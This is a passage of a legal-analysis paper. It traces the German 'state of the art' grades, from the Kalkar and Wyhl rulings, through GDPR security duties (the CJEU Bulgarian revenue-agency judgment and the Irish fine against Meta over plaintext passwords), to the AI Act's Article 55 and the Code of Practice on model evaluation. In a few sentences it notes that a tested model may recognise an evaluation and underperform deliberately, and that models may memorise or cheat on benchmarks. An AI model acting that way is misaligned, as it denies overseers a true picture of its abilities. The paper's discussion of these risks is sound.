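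According to a later court's summary, quoted in a brief published by the physicians' organisation IPPNW, the Wyhl judgment held that administrative courts may not replace the executive's assessment of scientific disputes, or of the resulting risks, with their own. The Wyhl judges cited the Kalkar ruling for this. The Kalkar judges had called the executive better equipped than parliament to adjust safety measures, but they had not compared it with the courts. They had also named courts among the bodies that make up for what the statute leaves unspecified. The Wyhl judgment therefore settled how far courts may review the executive's assessment, which the Kalkar ruling had left open.

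There was a practical reason to settle it this way. Papier (1981) had criticised the system for large projects as dysfunctional, partly because a full administrative procedure was followed by up to three levels of court proceedings. If every court repeated the risk assessment, the authority and then three courts might each have to decide whether the same vessel could burst.

Lawyers came to call the doctrine the *Funktionsvorbehalt*, meaning that assessing risk is the executive's function. Courts still applied it when livestock farmers challenged a licence for storing nuclear fuel. The Bundesverwaltungsgericht (2012) records the lower court's view that only the licensing authority is responsible for identifying and evaluating the risk.

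Judges can still overturn a licence. A resident may challenge a radiation limit, for example, by showing that it rests on flawed scientific assumptions. Courts invalidated several licences for the plant at Mülheim-Kärlich because of procedural errors and because the authority had disregarded earthquake risks. A court can thus fault an authority for overlooking a danger, but it has much less freedom to find that the authority weighed the evidence wrongly.

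The authority won in court over the Wyhl power station, but the state government refused further licences because the protests continued, and the plant was never completed.

### What depends on a licence

The basic permission to use open terms does not depend on licensing. The Kalkar judges discussed all three grades as options for technical law in general, and their example of the lowest grade concerned goods entering the market, not a plant awaiting approval. The rest of their reasoning depends more on having an authority that examines each plant before it runs.

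Under the Atomic Energy Act, the authority could license a plant in stages, from site approval to operation. At the first stage, it had to make a provisional safety assessment of the whole plant, which it refined at later stages. The operator had to supply the evidence, and any gaps counted against the operator. Members of the public could read the documents and object at a hearing. By the time the reactor started, the authority had turned the open term into specific conditions for that plant.

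Article 55 of the AI Act does not provide for such a licence. It leaves the same regulatory deficit, but the provider fills it first by deciding what a state-of-the-art evaluation is, and the AI Office may disagree later.

The Kalkar judges let the executive determine which residual risks the public must accept, and they relied on it to keep adjusting the safety measures. A provider that judges its own product has a financial interest in the outcome, so the ruling offers little support for treating a provider's view of acceptable risk like an authority's.

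The judicial restraint in the Wyhl judgment has the same limit. The judges deferred because an authority had already examined the science. By analogy, a court might defer to the AI Office's assessment after an investigation, but it would not have the same reason to defer to a provider's own evaluation.

A licence weakened dynamic protection in one respect. Courts reviewing a challenged licence applied the knowledge available on the day the authority issued it. If safety technology improved after the plant had started, the authority could order changes, but the public often had to pay for them, because the operator bore the cost only if its plant posed a "significant danger", which was hard to prove. Winter counts this duty to compensate among the serious failings of German nuclear law. A duty that does not depend on a licence has no such cut-off date, so a legislator can require a company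 to keep up with the state of the art for as long as its product is on the market.

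## The state of the art in GDPR security duties

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied across the EU since 25 May 2018, requires anyone who holds personal data to keep it secure for as long as they hold it. This duty does not depend on a licence. It falls mainly on the "controller", meaning the company, public body or person that decides why and how to process the data.

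### What Article 32 requires

Article 32(1) requires controllers, and the processors that handle data on their behalf, to ensure a level of security "appropriate to the risk". In choosing technical and organisational measures, they must take into account the state of the art, the costs of implementation, the nature, scope, context and purposes of the processing, and the likelihood and severity of possible harm to people.

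The GDPR requires controllers to provide appropriate security, and the state of the art is one of several factors in deciding what is appropriate. A bakery that keeps a list of email addresses for its newsletter can comply with measures well short of the best on the market. Article 55 of the AI Act uses stricter wording. It requires evaluation protocols and tools to reflect the state of the art, and that clause does not mention cost.

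### The Board's definition and its source

The most detailed official explanation of "state of the art" in the GDPR is in *Guidelines 4/2019 on Article 25 Data Protection by Design and by Default* (2020), from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national data protection authorities. The guidelines cover Article 25, which sets a related duty to build data protection into systems and also refers to the state of the art.

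According to the Board, controllers must take account of current technical progress "that is available in the market". They must follow new developments and understand how technology can create risks as well as reduce them. The standard also covers organisational measures, such as staff training and internal policies, because poor organisation can make good technology useless, for example when staff keep the key to an encrypted database in a shared folder.

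In a footnote to the guidelines, the Board cites the Kalkar ruling, which it says "may provide the foundation" for an objective method of defining "state of the art". Like the ruling, the footnote places the state of the art in the middle of three grades, so it is one documented way the German scale entered EU guidance.

The Board departs from the German definition in two ways. First, it equates the state of the art with whatever exists on the market and is "most effective" in achieving the objectives, so only the best method qualifies. Under the German Immission Control Act, several advanced methods could qualify if each has shown its practical suitability. Second, the Board leaves out the separate requirement of practical suitability, although a company could hardly show that a product is the most effective without evidence that it works.

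The footnote is cautious, and the guidelines do not bind the courts. The Court of Justice (CJEU), the EU's highest court, has final authority over what the GDPR means. In *VB v Natsionalna agentsia za prihodite* (C-340/21, 2023), it repeated that a term of EU law normally has a single meaning throughout the Union, unless the law refers to national law. Courts derive that meaning from the provision's wording, purpose and context. They may find the Kalkar scale useful, but a German court's use of it does not oblige them to adopt it.

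The Board also accepts recognised standards, certifications and codes of conduct as indications of the state of the art. A controller should take them into account if they offer a high level of protection, but must still check that they suit its own processing.

### From a risk to a justified measure

In C-340/21, the CJEU divided the assessment under Article 32 into two stages. The first is to identify what kind of breach could happen, how likely it is and how it would affect the people concerned. The second is to check whether the controller's measures are appropriate to those risks, given the state of the art, the cost and the circumstances of the processing.

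Suppose a fertility clinic lets 40 doctors and nurses take home laptops that contain patient files. The obvious danger is that someone steals a laptop from a car. The harm would be severe, because the thief could learn who is having treatment and why. With 40 laptops leaving the building, the clinic should expect to lose one eventually.

The clinic then looks at what it can buy. A login password would stop a curious relative, but a thief could take out the disk and read it on another computer. Disk encryption makes the files unreadable without a key. A remote-access system keeps every file on the clinic's server, so a stolen laptop contains none. Suppose encryption costs EUR 2,000 a year for all the laptops and remote access costs EUR 60,000.

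The clinic can rule out relying on the login password, which does little to protect against theft, which the clinic identified as its main risk. Encryption is much better and costs EUR 50 per laptop. The choice between encryption and remote access is closer. Remote access is safer, but it costs EUR 58,000 more, and encryption already removes most of the danger. The extra protection is mainly against a thief who also has the key, so the clinic has a reasonable case for choosing encryption.

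The clinic should also write that case down, because it must be able to demonstrate compliance. The EDPB lets controllers show that a measure is effective either with an indicator they choose or by explaining their reasoning. The clinic could report each month how many of the 40 laptops have encryption switched on.

### What cost can excuse

Remote access is the state of the art in this example under the Board's definition, because it is on the market and the most effective option. The clinic may choose something weaker because Article 32 lists cost as a separate factor. If cost were part of the definition, remote access would be the state of the art for a hospital group that can afford it but not for the clinic. Schmitz also separated cost from the state of the art when she argued that the standard does not depend on a company's means.

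Because of this separation, the clinic has to explain why it stopped below the best available measure, and its explanation may not stay valid. If the price of remote access falls to EUR 3,000, the clinic will struggle to defend encryption alone, although neither technology has changed. Recital 83, part of the GDPR's explanatory introduction, relates the cost to the risks and the kind of data, so a clinic may have to pay for a measure that a garden centre with a customer list could reject as too expensive.

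The Board adds that a controller need not spend a disproportionate amount if a cheaper measure is also effective, but the controller cannot use cost to justify going without effective protection. If the clinic could afford nothing better than the login password, it would have to keep patient files off the laptops.

The law is less clear about what happens if no measure on the market is good enough at any price. Under the German middle grade, an operator that uses the best available technology has done its duty. The Board says the chosen measures must, "independent of cost", prevent processing that violates the GDPR's principles, which suggests that the controller may not go ahead with the processing. The CJEU describes the duty as avoiding breaches "in so far as it is at all possible", which is closer to the German answer, but the judges were not considering processing that is too dangerous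 to carry out at all.

### Article 25 and the duty to keep up

Article 25 refers to the state of the art for every principle of data protection, not just security. These principles include collecting no more data than necessary and deleting what is no longer needed. The article applies both when the controller decides how to process data and during the processing.

The EDPB treats buying software and hardware as part of the planning phase. A school that wants a new system for pupils' records must therefore compare the available protection before it signs a contract, while it can still easily change its mind. Once the system is running, the school has to follow technical developments, reassess the risks and check regularly that its safeguards still work. If it hires a processor to run the system, it has to review that firm's operations too.

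The Board applies this to systems older than the GDPR. It also warns that a measure may stop giving adequate protection, and that a controller who fails to notice may breach Article 25.

Article 32 leads to a similar result for security, although it does not name the two points in time. It lists regular testing of security measures among its examples of what may be appropriate, and Article 24 requires controllers to review and update their measures where necessary. A controller therefore cannot rely on what was known on the day it switched its system on, whereas the holder of a German nuclear licence could rely on what was known when the licence was granted if neighbours challenged it in court.

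### Who has to prove that security was good enough

The case behind C-340/21 began on 15 July 2019, when Bulgarian media reported that hackers had broken into the National Revenue Agency's computer system. Personal data from the system had appeared online. The attack affected more than 6 million people, and several hundred of them sued.

One claimant, VB, asked for 1,000 leva (about EUR 510) because she feared someone might misuse her data or even blackmail or kidnap her. The administrative court in Sofia dismissed her claim, partly because she had not proved that the agency had neglected its security. She appealed, and Bulgaria's Supreme Administrative Court asked the CJEU how to interpret the GDPR. A case note, *A Closer Look at the GDPR's Security Requirements* (2024), calls the resulting judgment of 14 December 2023 the first to deal specifically with the regulation's security requirements.

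The CJEU held that a successful attack does not by itself prove that the controller's measures were inadequate. The GDPR requires controllers to reduce risks, not eliminate them. It also requires them to be able to demonstrate that their measures were appropriate, which would be pointless if every breach proved those measures inadequate.

But the controller bears the burden of proof. The agency had to show that its security was appropriate, and VB did not have to identify what was wrong with it. The judges reasoned that the right to compensation would otherwise lose much of its effect. Someone in VB's position can hardly know how a tax authority configures its servers.

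National courts must then examine what the measures were, how the controller applied them and what effect they had in practice. The controller has some discretion in choosing the measures, but a court may not consider only what the controller intended. If the clinic has a policy of encrypting every laptop but half the staff have switched the encryption off, the policy will not help the clinic much.

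This review is closer than the Wyhl judgment allows when a nuclear authority has assessed someone else's plant. The Bulgarian agency was also a public authority, but it was defending its own security measures, and the CJEU did not give it the same deference.

A court's review of security measures will often depend on technical evidence. The CJEU ruled that national courts may not treat an expert report as necessary in every case or automatically accept one as sufficient. A report may be unnecessary if an independent authority has recently reviewed the measures. That review has to be recent because controllers must keep their measures up to date.

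The judges repeat the phrase "state of the art" from Article 32 without defining it. In a dispute, the controller will still have to produce evidence of which measures were available and explain why its choice was good enough.

A controller that cannot do so may owe substantial compensation. It is not exempt merely because criminals carried out the attack, but it can avoid paying by proving that no failure of its own caused the damage. *Cybercrime* (2023), the CJEU's press release on the judgment, highlights the ruling that fear of misuse can in itself be compensable damage. If each of the 6 million people affected won the sum VB claimed, the agency would owe about EUR 3 billion.

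### Three ways to store a password

Password storage is a useful test of the standard because engineers largely agree on which methods are better. The worst method is to keep passwords in plain text, as users typed them. Anyone who can open the file can log in as any user and try the same passwords on other websites.

A website can check a password without storing the password itself. It can store a "hash", the result of a calculation that is easy to perform but practically impossible to reverse. When the user logs in, the site repeats the calculation on the password entered and compares the results.

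An attacker who steals the hashes can still guess the passwords by hashing one possibility after another until he finds a match. Older hash functions make this easier because they are fast. There are about 209 billion possible passwords of eight lower-case letters. If his computer can test 10 billion a second, it will get through them all in about 21 seconds. Identical passwords also produce identical hashes, so he can check each guess against every stolen account at once.

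Modern password storage removes both advantages. The site adds a "salt", a random string that differs for each user, to the password before hashing it, so the attacker has to repeat the work for every account. The site also uses a deliberately slow hash function. If that function limits the attacker to 10,000 guesses a second, the same search takes about eight months for a single account.

Storing passwords in plain text falls below all three German grades. Fast hashing without a salt was once common, but it no longer qualifies because attackers have practical ways to defeat it. Slow, salted hashing is proven, widely accepted and available in free software, so it satisfies the accepted rules and is also a plausible minimum for the state of the art. A company that uses it therefore has little reason to fear a dispute about whether it meets the state of the art. Companies can hardly cite cost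 as a reason for not using it.

The age of a system is not much of an excuse either. A website that has used fast hashes since 2008 cannot turn them back into passwords, but it can immediately run the old hashes through a slow, salted function, then replace each one with a new hash of the password when the user next logs in.

### The fine against Meta

In a decision of 26 September 2024, the Irish Data Protection Commission (2024) applied Article 32 and found that Meta Platforms Ireland, the company responsible for Facebook in Europe, had not protected passwords properly. Meta's normal method was modern and used a salt, a slow function called scrypt and a cryptographic key.

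Like most large services, Facebook keeps logs, which are records of what its software does, so that engineers can find faults. In November and December 2018, changes to the code of Facebook Lite, a smaller version of the app, caused some of these logs to record passwords in plain text. When Meta discovered this in January 2019, the logs contained the passwords of tens of millions of EU users, and Meta staff could technically access them.

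Meta had a safeguard against this kind of error, called a sanitisation framework, which was code that removed sensitive data before the system wrote it to a log. The code ran on Facebook's main servers, and Meta's engineers assumed that data from Facebook Lite would pass through those servers first. But some of the data went into the logs directly from the Facebook Lite server, which had no such filter.

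The decision follows the steps the CJEU had set out nine months earlier. The Data Protection Commission rated the severity of the risk as high, because a password gives access to everything in a user's account and perhaps to accounts elsewhere. It rated the likelihood as moderate, because Meta's other measures reduced it. It then asked whether those measures were enough.

Meta relied on "defence in depth", a combination of safeguards that included staff training, secure coding, access controls, automatic deletion and tools for finding sensitive data. It also argued that nobody can prevent every accidental recording of a password, and that finding and fixing the fault showed that its security worked. It did not argue that a filter on the Facebook Lite server would have cost too much.

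The Irish authority agreed that the GDPR does not require perfect security. But training and careful coding only make errors less likely, and Meta needed a way to catch the errors that still occurred. Its detection tools and manual reviews caught them too late, taking three months to find and correct the larger leak. The authority concluded that Meta had failed to apply "a known state-of-the-art measure" to the Facebook Lite server. Meta built a filter for that server after the discovery, and the authority took this as proof that the filter had been feasible.

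Meta's internal investigation found no sign that anyone had abused the passwords, but for the authority, that did not answer whether the security had been appropriate beforehand. The CJEU reasoned about the Bulgarian attack that a breach does not prove that security was poor, and by the same logic Meta could not prove its security was good by pointing to the lack of known abuse.

The Data Protection Commission's (2024) summary of the decision lists EUR 91 million in fines against Meta. Of this, EUR 75 million was for inadequate security, EUR 8 million for failing to report the larger breach in time, and EUR 8 million for failing to document the two breaches.

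### Which grade Meta failed to meet

The authority's wording suggests that the state of the art decided the case, but its evidence points to a lower standard. Meta had described data sanitisation as "an industry-wide practice" and called its own filter state of the art. The authority could use these statements against Meta, so it did not have to survey the market or choose between experts who disagreed.

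The finding that a security breach had occurred also relied on common practice. According to the summary, Meta departed from "generally recognised industry standards" for storing passwords. When the Data Protection Commission (2024) announced the fine, its deputy commissioner, Graham Doyle, said it was "widely accepted" that companies should not store passwords in plain text. Both phrases describe the lowest grade in German law, the generally accepted rules of technology, so Meta would probably have lost under that standard too.

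A case would test the middle grade if the company did what most of its competitors do while a better method was on the market. To fine that company, an authority would have to prove that the better method was available and worked, and explain why its cost did not justify leaving it out. The authority did not have to do this in the Meta decision. One fine cannot show how authorities across the EU enforce Article 32, but this one is weak evidence that they hold companies to more than accepted practice.

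The Kalkar ruling did not affect the outcome either. The Data Protection Commission applied the Board's guidelines to Article 32 by analogy, since Articles 25 and 32 list the same factors. For the state of the art, it cited the page of the guidelines that contains the Kalkar footnote, and it mentioned the TeleTrusT guideline as an attempt to describe the state of the art in more detail.

Meta also claimed that its internal tools were state of the art, but admitted that there was less public data about how well they worked because it had built them for its own systems. The authority did not need to test this claim, since the relevant tool was missing from the server where the leak occurred. C-340/21 suggests that Meta would have had to prove the tool's quality if that had been in dispute, at least against users claiming damages. A company that keeps its methods private therefore needs test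 results that it can show to a court.

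## What the AI Act and the Code require of model evaluation

The GDPR lets a company choose a weaker safeguard if the best one costs too much for the risk involved. Article 55(1)(a) of the AI Act gives providers of systemic-risk models less discretion. They must evaluate their models "in accordance with standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". The evaluation must include adversarial testing, in which testers attack the model to find its weaknesses.

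The EU amended the Act in July 2026 but left the evaluation duty unchanged. The consolidated text of 27 July, reproduced in Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models*, contains the same words that *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) quoted in February. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) calls the later deadlines for high-risk AI systems the most significant change.

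### How tightly the words bind

The AI Act's "in accordance with" is stricter than the GDPR's "taking into account". An AI provider that rejects every state-of-the-art protocol as too expensive and runs a simpler test has not evaluated its model in accordance with such a protocol.

The provider could still appeal to proportionality, a general principle of EU law. The Code adopts this principle, citing Article 56(2)(d) of the Act, but relates the effort of an assessment to the size of the risk. A provider might therefore justify running fewer tests on a less dangerous model. A provider with a dangerous model and little money has a weaker case, although the Code gives small companies some relief, such as less detailed reports.

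Under Article 55, the evaluation must follow the protocol, but the protocol need only "reflect" the state of the art, which is a looser requirement. Article 51(3) uses the same verb for the threshold of 10^25 operations, which the Commission must amend when necessary so that it reflects the state of the art. A threshold that officials revise only from time to time cannot keep up with every advance, so "reflect" seems to allow some delay. The comparison is imperfect because "state of the art" refers to the level that models and hardware have reached in Article 51, but to the quality of the testing in Article 55. Still, a provider can reasonably argue that its protocol does not become unlawful as soon as someone publishes a better one.

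The legislators used weaker words in nearby provisions. Article 55(1)(d) requires an "adequate" level of cybersecurity, and Article 51 requires only "appropriate" tools for deciding whether a model has high-impact capabilities. "State of the art" is therefore hard to read as meaning just "good enough".

Adversarial testing is the only method the clause names, and the provider must both conduct and document it. A provider that runs excellent benchmarks but no adversarial testing therefore breaches the duty, as does one that red-teams its model without documenting the attacks.

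Beyond that, the clause leaves the provider to decide which dangers to test for, how often to test and how much testing is enough. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* criticises the Act for making evaluation a legal duty "without stabilizing its technical meaning". It argues that this leaves providers to define evaluation themselves while specialists still disagree about how to evaluate models.

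### Three readings of "standardised"

The word "standardised" is hard to reconcile with "state of the art", because it suggests a settled method, while the state of the art can include methods that are not yet generally accepted. Suppose two laboratories develop a better test of hacking skill in January, and three out of ten providers use it by June. The test may already be state of the art, but few people would call it standard. By the time all ten providers run it in the same way, a better test may exist. Hardly any protocol could satisfy both terms in their fullest sense.

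No harmonised standard for Article 55 exists yet. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (2026) describes the standards in preparation for the Act, including prEN 18229-2, a draft on accuracy and robustness, but that draft is for high-risk systems. An engineer would probably take "standardised" to mean that a standards body has issued the protocol, but if Article 55 required an official standard, the duty that has applied to providers since August 2025 would have been impossible to meet.

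The text of the Act is also evidence against this reading. Under Article 55(2), providers may rely on a code of practice "until a harmonised standard is published", so the legislators foresaw a period in which the duty applied without one. Even after publication, a provider may comply by other means, which would make little sense if only an official standard could satisfy the duty.

Other standards bodies could fill some of the gap. Under the Code, signatories may be able to rely on international standards as far as these cover its provisions. But the Code does not require them to, and the option does not help where no standard exists for the danger in question.

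"Standardised" could also mean that several providers use the same protocol, so the AI Office could compare their models directly. This would not require a harmonised standard, since companies can agree on a test among themselves, and the Code encourages them to share evaluation methods and infrastructure.

But this reading of "standardised" has the same weakness as the generally accepted rules of technology, because providers could keep a better test from becoming "standardised" by declining to adopt it. A provider that discovered a new danger would have no shared protocol to test for it. Where the legislators wanted comparable results, they also said so explicitly, as in Article 53(5), which lets the Commission set measurement methods for parts of a model's technical documentation so that the results are "comparable and verifiable".

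On the least demanding reading, a protocol is standardised if the provider has written it down and another team could repeat it. A school can give a standardised exam that no other school uses, as long as every pupil gets the same questions, time and marking scheme. A protocol for evaluating a model might specify which tools the model may use, how many attempts it gets and what counts as success.

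A provider can do this as soon as it has designed a new test, so this reading is compatible with both the lack of a harmonised standard and the state of the art. It also suits adversarial testing best, because testers cannot script every attack in advance, but a protocol can fix how long they work and what access they have. The Code has a similar requirement, "reproducibility", which means that others can obtain consistent results with the same data, code and conditions.

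The requirement to reflect the state of the art governs the quality of the test, so a provider that wrote down a poor test and repeated it faithfully would not comply. If "standardised" means only that a test is written down and repeated the same way, it adds little to "protocols", because a protocol is already a written procedure. But the clause also applies the word to tools, and without it a provider could change its software from one test to the next.

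For now, "documented and repeatable" is the most workable reading. Whether a test is shared can still matter as evidence. If several providers and outside laboratories run the same good test, a provider that replaces it with its own should have to explain why. Other readers may disagree. Institute for Law & AI's *Announcing the Cambridge Commentary on EU General-Purpose AI Law* (2026), which introduces the first scholarly commentary devoted to this part of the Act, quotes the commentary's general editor as saying that many of the most consequential provisions "admit of more than one reasonable interpretation".

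### The weaker wording in Article 8

The Act uses different wording for high-risk AI systems, such as software that sorts job applications or assesses credit. Under the 2024 text of Article 8(1), reproduced in Springlex's *Article 8 Compliance with the requirements* (2024), these systems must meet the Act's requirements "taking into account" their purpose and the "generally acknowledged state of the art".

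This wording is weaker in two ways. "Taking into account" makes the state of the art one consideration among others, as in the GDPR. "Generally acknowledged" brings back the test of professional opinion that German law applies at its lowest grade, the "generally accepted rules of technology". Like the Blue Guide's similar phrase, the wording mixes two German grades, but in practice it is closer to the lowest. If a few researchers have a better way to detect bias in recruitment software, the software's maker can answer that the field does not yet generally acknowledge the method.

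Article 55 does not contain the words "generally acknowledged". A lawyer would argue that the legislators left them out on purpose, so a provider cannot defend a weak evaluation by pointing to general opinion. On this argument, Article 55 corresponds to the German middle grade.

The history of the Act weakens the argument. Lawmakers added the rules for general-purpose models later in the negotiations, as a separate set (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026, *Regulating AI Agents*), so the people who wrote Article 55 may never have compared it with Article 8. An opponent could add that "standardised" serves the same purpose as "generally acknowledged", because a method usually becomes standard by gaining acceptance.

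That last point depends on reading "standardised" as "shared", which has the problems described above. The different wording therefore supports the middle grade but does not settle the question alone. The purpose of the rules also supports the middle grade. They apply to the most advanced models, whose dangers may be new, and a test that the whole field already acknowledges may have been designed for weaker models.

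Decisions on Article 8 will not clarify the matter soon. Gardhouse and colleagues report that the duties for high-risk systems now start on 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system. The AI Office may have to interpret Article 55 well before then.

### How a provider can show that it complies

Under Article 56, the AI Office must encourage and facilitate codes of practice, which should cover at least the duties in Articles 53 and 55 (RGPD, *Article 56 Codes of practice*). Under Article 55(2), a provider may rely on a code to show that it complies until a harmonised standard is published. Once there is a standard, a provider that follows it is presumed to conform, as far as the standard covers the duty. A provider that uses neither must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission assesses.

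Following the Code creates no presumption of conformity under Article 55(2), but the European Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that the Code is an adequate tool for demonstrating compliance. If a signatory follows it closely, the Commission will find it awkward to argue that the Code's methods were never good enough.

A company that has not signed the Code, such as Meta, may use its own methods, but it must still prove that its evaluation reflects the state of the art. The word "adequate" describes how the company proves its compliance and does not lower that standard.

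A code cannot change the duty either. *It's complicated* (2025) argues that the committees that write harmonised standards have considerable discretion but must stay within the law. The same should apply to the drafters of a voluntary code. Article 55 would prevail if the Code allowed weaker tests than the Article requires, and any stricter requirements in the Code would not bind a company that had never signed it.

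### Best practice and the state of the art in the Code

The Code defines "state of the art", a term the Act leaves undefined. The glossary by Samwald and colleagues describes it as "the forefront of relevant research, governance, and technology that goes beyond best practice". Best practice means the methods "accepted amongst providers" of systemic-risk models as the best for assessing and reducing the risks at a given time.

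A third entry, for "appropriate", ranks these terms. A signatory can take an appropriate measure by using best practice, the state of the art, or "more innovative" methods that go beyond the state of the art. The Code therefore has three levels, although they do not exactly match the three German grades.

Best practice is the level most like the generally accepted rules of technology, because both depend on what a profession accepts. But best practice under the Code depends only on the views of providers, who are few and all have an interest in the answer, while German courts look to practising engineers in general. Best practice also includes only the methods that providers consider *best*, whereas a method can belong to the generally accepted rules even if better ones exist. If eight out of ten providers agree that a test is the best, it is already best practice, even if only two of them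 run it.

The state of the art has to go beyond this, so a signatory cannot meet a state-of-the-art requirement merely by showing that its competitors accept its method. This is the clearest difference from Article 8, where general acknowledgement counts in the provider's favour.

### Where the Code demands the state of the art

The Code does not apply this level to everything. It reserves it mainly for finding out how dangerous a model is:

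- Each signatory must have a state-of-the-art Framework, which is its written policy for managing systemic risks, and must keep it at that level (Commitment 1 and Measures 1.1 and 1.3).
- Model evaluations must be at least state of the art (Measure 3.2).
- So must the methods for modelling a risk, which means working out the steps by which a model could cause harm (Measure 3.3), and for estimating how likely and how severe the harm is (Measure 3.4).
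- Appendix 3 extends the requirement to elicitation, meaning the technical work of bringing out everything a model can do, and to tests of whether the safeguards hold.

The safeguards themselves and the monitoring of a model after release need only be "appropriate". A signatory could thus install an ordinary filter against dangerous questions but would have to test it with state-of-the-art attacks. Recital (a) narrows this difference by stating that appropriate measures will "often" require at least the state of the art.

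*The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (2026) treats Measure 3.2 and Appendix 3 as making the evaluation duty in Article 55 concrete. Under the appendix, testers trying to bring out a model's abilities must at least match the skill of the people who might misuse it. If criminals could plausibly retrain the model and connect it to hacking software, testers must do so too, rather than test only the version an ordinary customer sees.

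The evaluation must also be valid, both as a measurement and as a guide to how the model behaves outside the laboratory. Under the appendix, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. The provider must normally have independent outside evaluators test the model, in addition to testing it with its own staff. Article 55(1)(a) does not mention outside evaluators, so a signatory accepts more than the article's wording requires.

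None of these rules specifies which tests are state of the art. The methods listed in Measure 3.2 are only examples, so the signatory must choose its own methods. Under Measure 10.1, it must also keep a written justification for its choice and provide that to the AI Office on request. It must keep its description of the evaluations for at least ten years after the model's release. A provider that follows these rules should be better prepared to defend its internal tools than Meta was in the Irish password case.

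A signatory to the Code must update its report on a model if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its case for releasing the model no longer holds. One example the Code gives of such grounds is a development that materially improves the state of the art of evaluation methods. Suppose a provider releases a model in March after testers fail to make it plan a cyberattack, and in September researchers publish a much better way of bringing out such abilities. If the new method seriously undermines the March result, the provider has to repeat the full risk assessment, even though the model has not changed.

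A signatory must also review its Framework at least once a year and, for its most capable models, must normally send the AI Office an updated report at least every six months. A provider therefore cannot ignore new methods for long by claiming to be unaware of them.

### When a simpler or different method is enough

Under an exception in Recital (a), a signatory need not adopt the state of the art if it can "conclusively" rule out a systemic risk with a less advanced method. For example, if a model fails at the first step of every practice cyberattack, even after testers have retrained it and given it good tools, the testers would learn little from an expensive simulation of an attack on a power grid.

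The exception is narrow because a failure can have several explanations. The model may be unable to do the task, the testers may have given it poor instructions, or it may have recognised the test and underperformed. To rule out the last two, the provider may need the elicitation techniques it hoped to avoid. The exception also helps only when the model fails the simple test, because if it succeeds, the provider needs a harder one.

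It is also unclear whether the exception covers model evaluations. The recital deals with "appropriate measures", whereas Measure 3.2 requires at least state-of-the-art evaluations, without exception. A strict reader would limit the recital to the parts of the Code that ask only for appropriate measures.

Recital (i) supports a more generous reading. Under it, signatories interpret every measure in light of its purpose, the assessment and reduction of systemic risks, and a costly test for a danger that the provider has already ruled out does not serve that purpose. The generous reading also fits the Code's stepwise design better. During development, signatories may run "lighter-touch" evaluations that need not follow Appendix 3, and the results help determine how much more they must do. But a provider that relies on this reading should expect to defend its claim that it has "conclusively"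 ruled out the danger.

Under Recital (f), if a provider can demonstrate equal or better safety outcomes by more efficient means, the innovation should count as advancing the state of the art. Suppose the leading test for a biological danger takes 12 weeks and costs EUR 400,000, and a provider develops an automated test that costs EUR 40,000. The provider runs both tests on three models, and both find the same dangerous abilities. It could then cite the recital to argue for using the cheaper test next time.

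The Code allows a cheaper test here only if it protects people at least as well, so a large saving cannot justify even a small loss of safety. The provider must also show that the cheaper test meets this condition, and agreement between the tests on three models is weak evidence about a fourth that is much more capable.

The recital adds that such innovations merit "consideration for wider adoption". That does not oblige competitors to use the new test.

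### Whether the Code asks for more than the German middle grade

The Code's definition could be stricter than the German one. "The forefront of relevant research" sounds like the highest German grade, which Breuer placed at the front of scientific progress. The Code's definition does not require a method to be available or shown to be suitable in practice. It also places the state of the art beyond best practice, the level that providers consider best.

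Suppose a university group publishes a new method for detecting when a model deliberately underperforms, after trying it on one small model. Taken literally, the Code's definition includes the method as soon as it is at the forefront of research. Under the German middle grade, the method would not count as state of the art until trials had made its practical suitability appear assured.

But other parts of the Code would exclude the new method. Measure 3.2 requires methods that are appropriate for the model and the risk, and Appendix 3 requires valid and reproducible results. A provider can hardly show that an experiment on one small model will give valid results for a model thousands of times larger. The Code as a whole therefore contains a test of practical suitability, although the glossary leaves it out. The text gives less support for requiring availability, so Eder and colleagues propose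 it as a separate criterion.

The glossary also allows for methods that are "more innovative" than the state of the art. If the state of the art included every promising research idea, it would be hard to say what those methods are. "Forefront" need not mean the highest grade, since Schmitz places the German middle grade at the front of technical development.

When no good enough method exists, the authority refuses the licence under the highest German grade. The Code is more lenient about evaluations. A signatory that searches early for qualified outside evaluators, for example through a public call lasting 20 business days, and finds none may continue without them, but it must account for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

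That decision can still stop a release. Under Measure 4.2, signatories may proceed only if they determine that the systemic risks are acceptable, with a safety margin for problems such as tests that fail to bring out a model's full abilities. This is in effect the separate rule that a middle-grade duty needs to keep an inadequately tested model off the market. Unlike with a nuclear licence, however, the provider sets the criteria for acceptable risk and applies them itself.

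On balance, the Code's "state of the art" falls at the upper end of the middle grade on the German scale. The table compares that scale with the Act's two formulas and the Code's three levels.

| Wording | What it asks of the provider | Nearest German grade |
|---|---|---|
| Article 8(1): "generally acknowledged state of the art" | To take into account what the field acknowledges | Between the lowest and middle grades, closer to the generally accepted rules |
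| Article 55(1)(a): protocols and tools "reflecting the state of the art" | To follow advanced, repeatable methods | State of the art, on the better reading |
| The Code: "best practice" | To use what providers accept as best | Generally accepted rules, or slightly above |
| The Code: "state of the art" | To go beyond what providers accept as best | State of the art, at its upper end |
| The Code: "more innovative" methods | Nothing, since these are optional | No equivalent |

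The Code may therefore require slightly more than Article 55. This will usually make no difference, because a method that is advanced, tested and on the market satisfies both. It could matter where all providers accept an advanced test as the best available, but a few researchers have developed a more advanced one. A signatory that keeps using the accepted test does not meet the Code's definition. It could still argue that the test reflects the state of the art under Article 55, but it would have to prove this without relying on the Code, as a non-signatory would.

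## Which grade today's frontier evaluation methods reach

A provider needs tests that meet the standard, whether Article 55 or the Code sets it. But *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) reports a significant shortage of tests that are both widely adopted and of sufficiently high quality.

A method's grade depends on whether most practitioners accept it, whether use or trials have shown that it works, and whether other companies can obtain it. An evaluation method can stop working even if nobody changes it, unlike a factory filter that catches 99% of dust and will still do so next year. A test that measured last year's models well may reveal little about this year's, because the newer models have memorized the answers or found a way to cheat.

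### Public benchmarks

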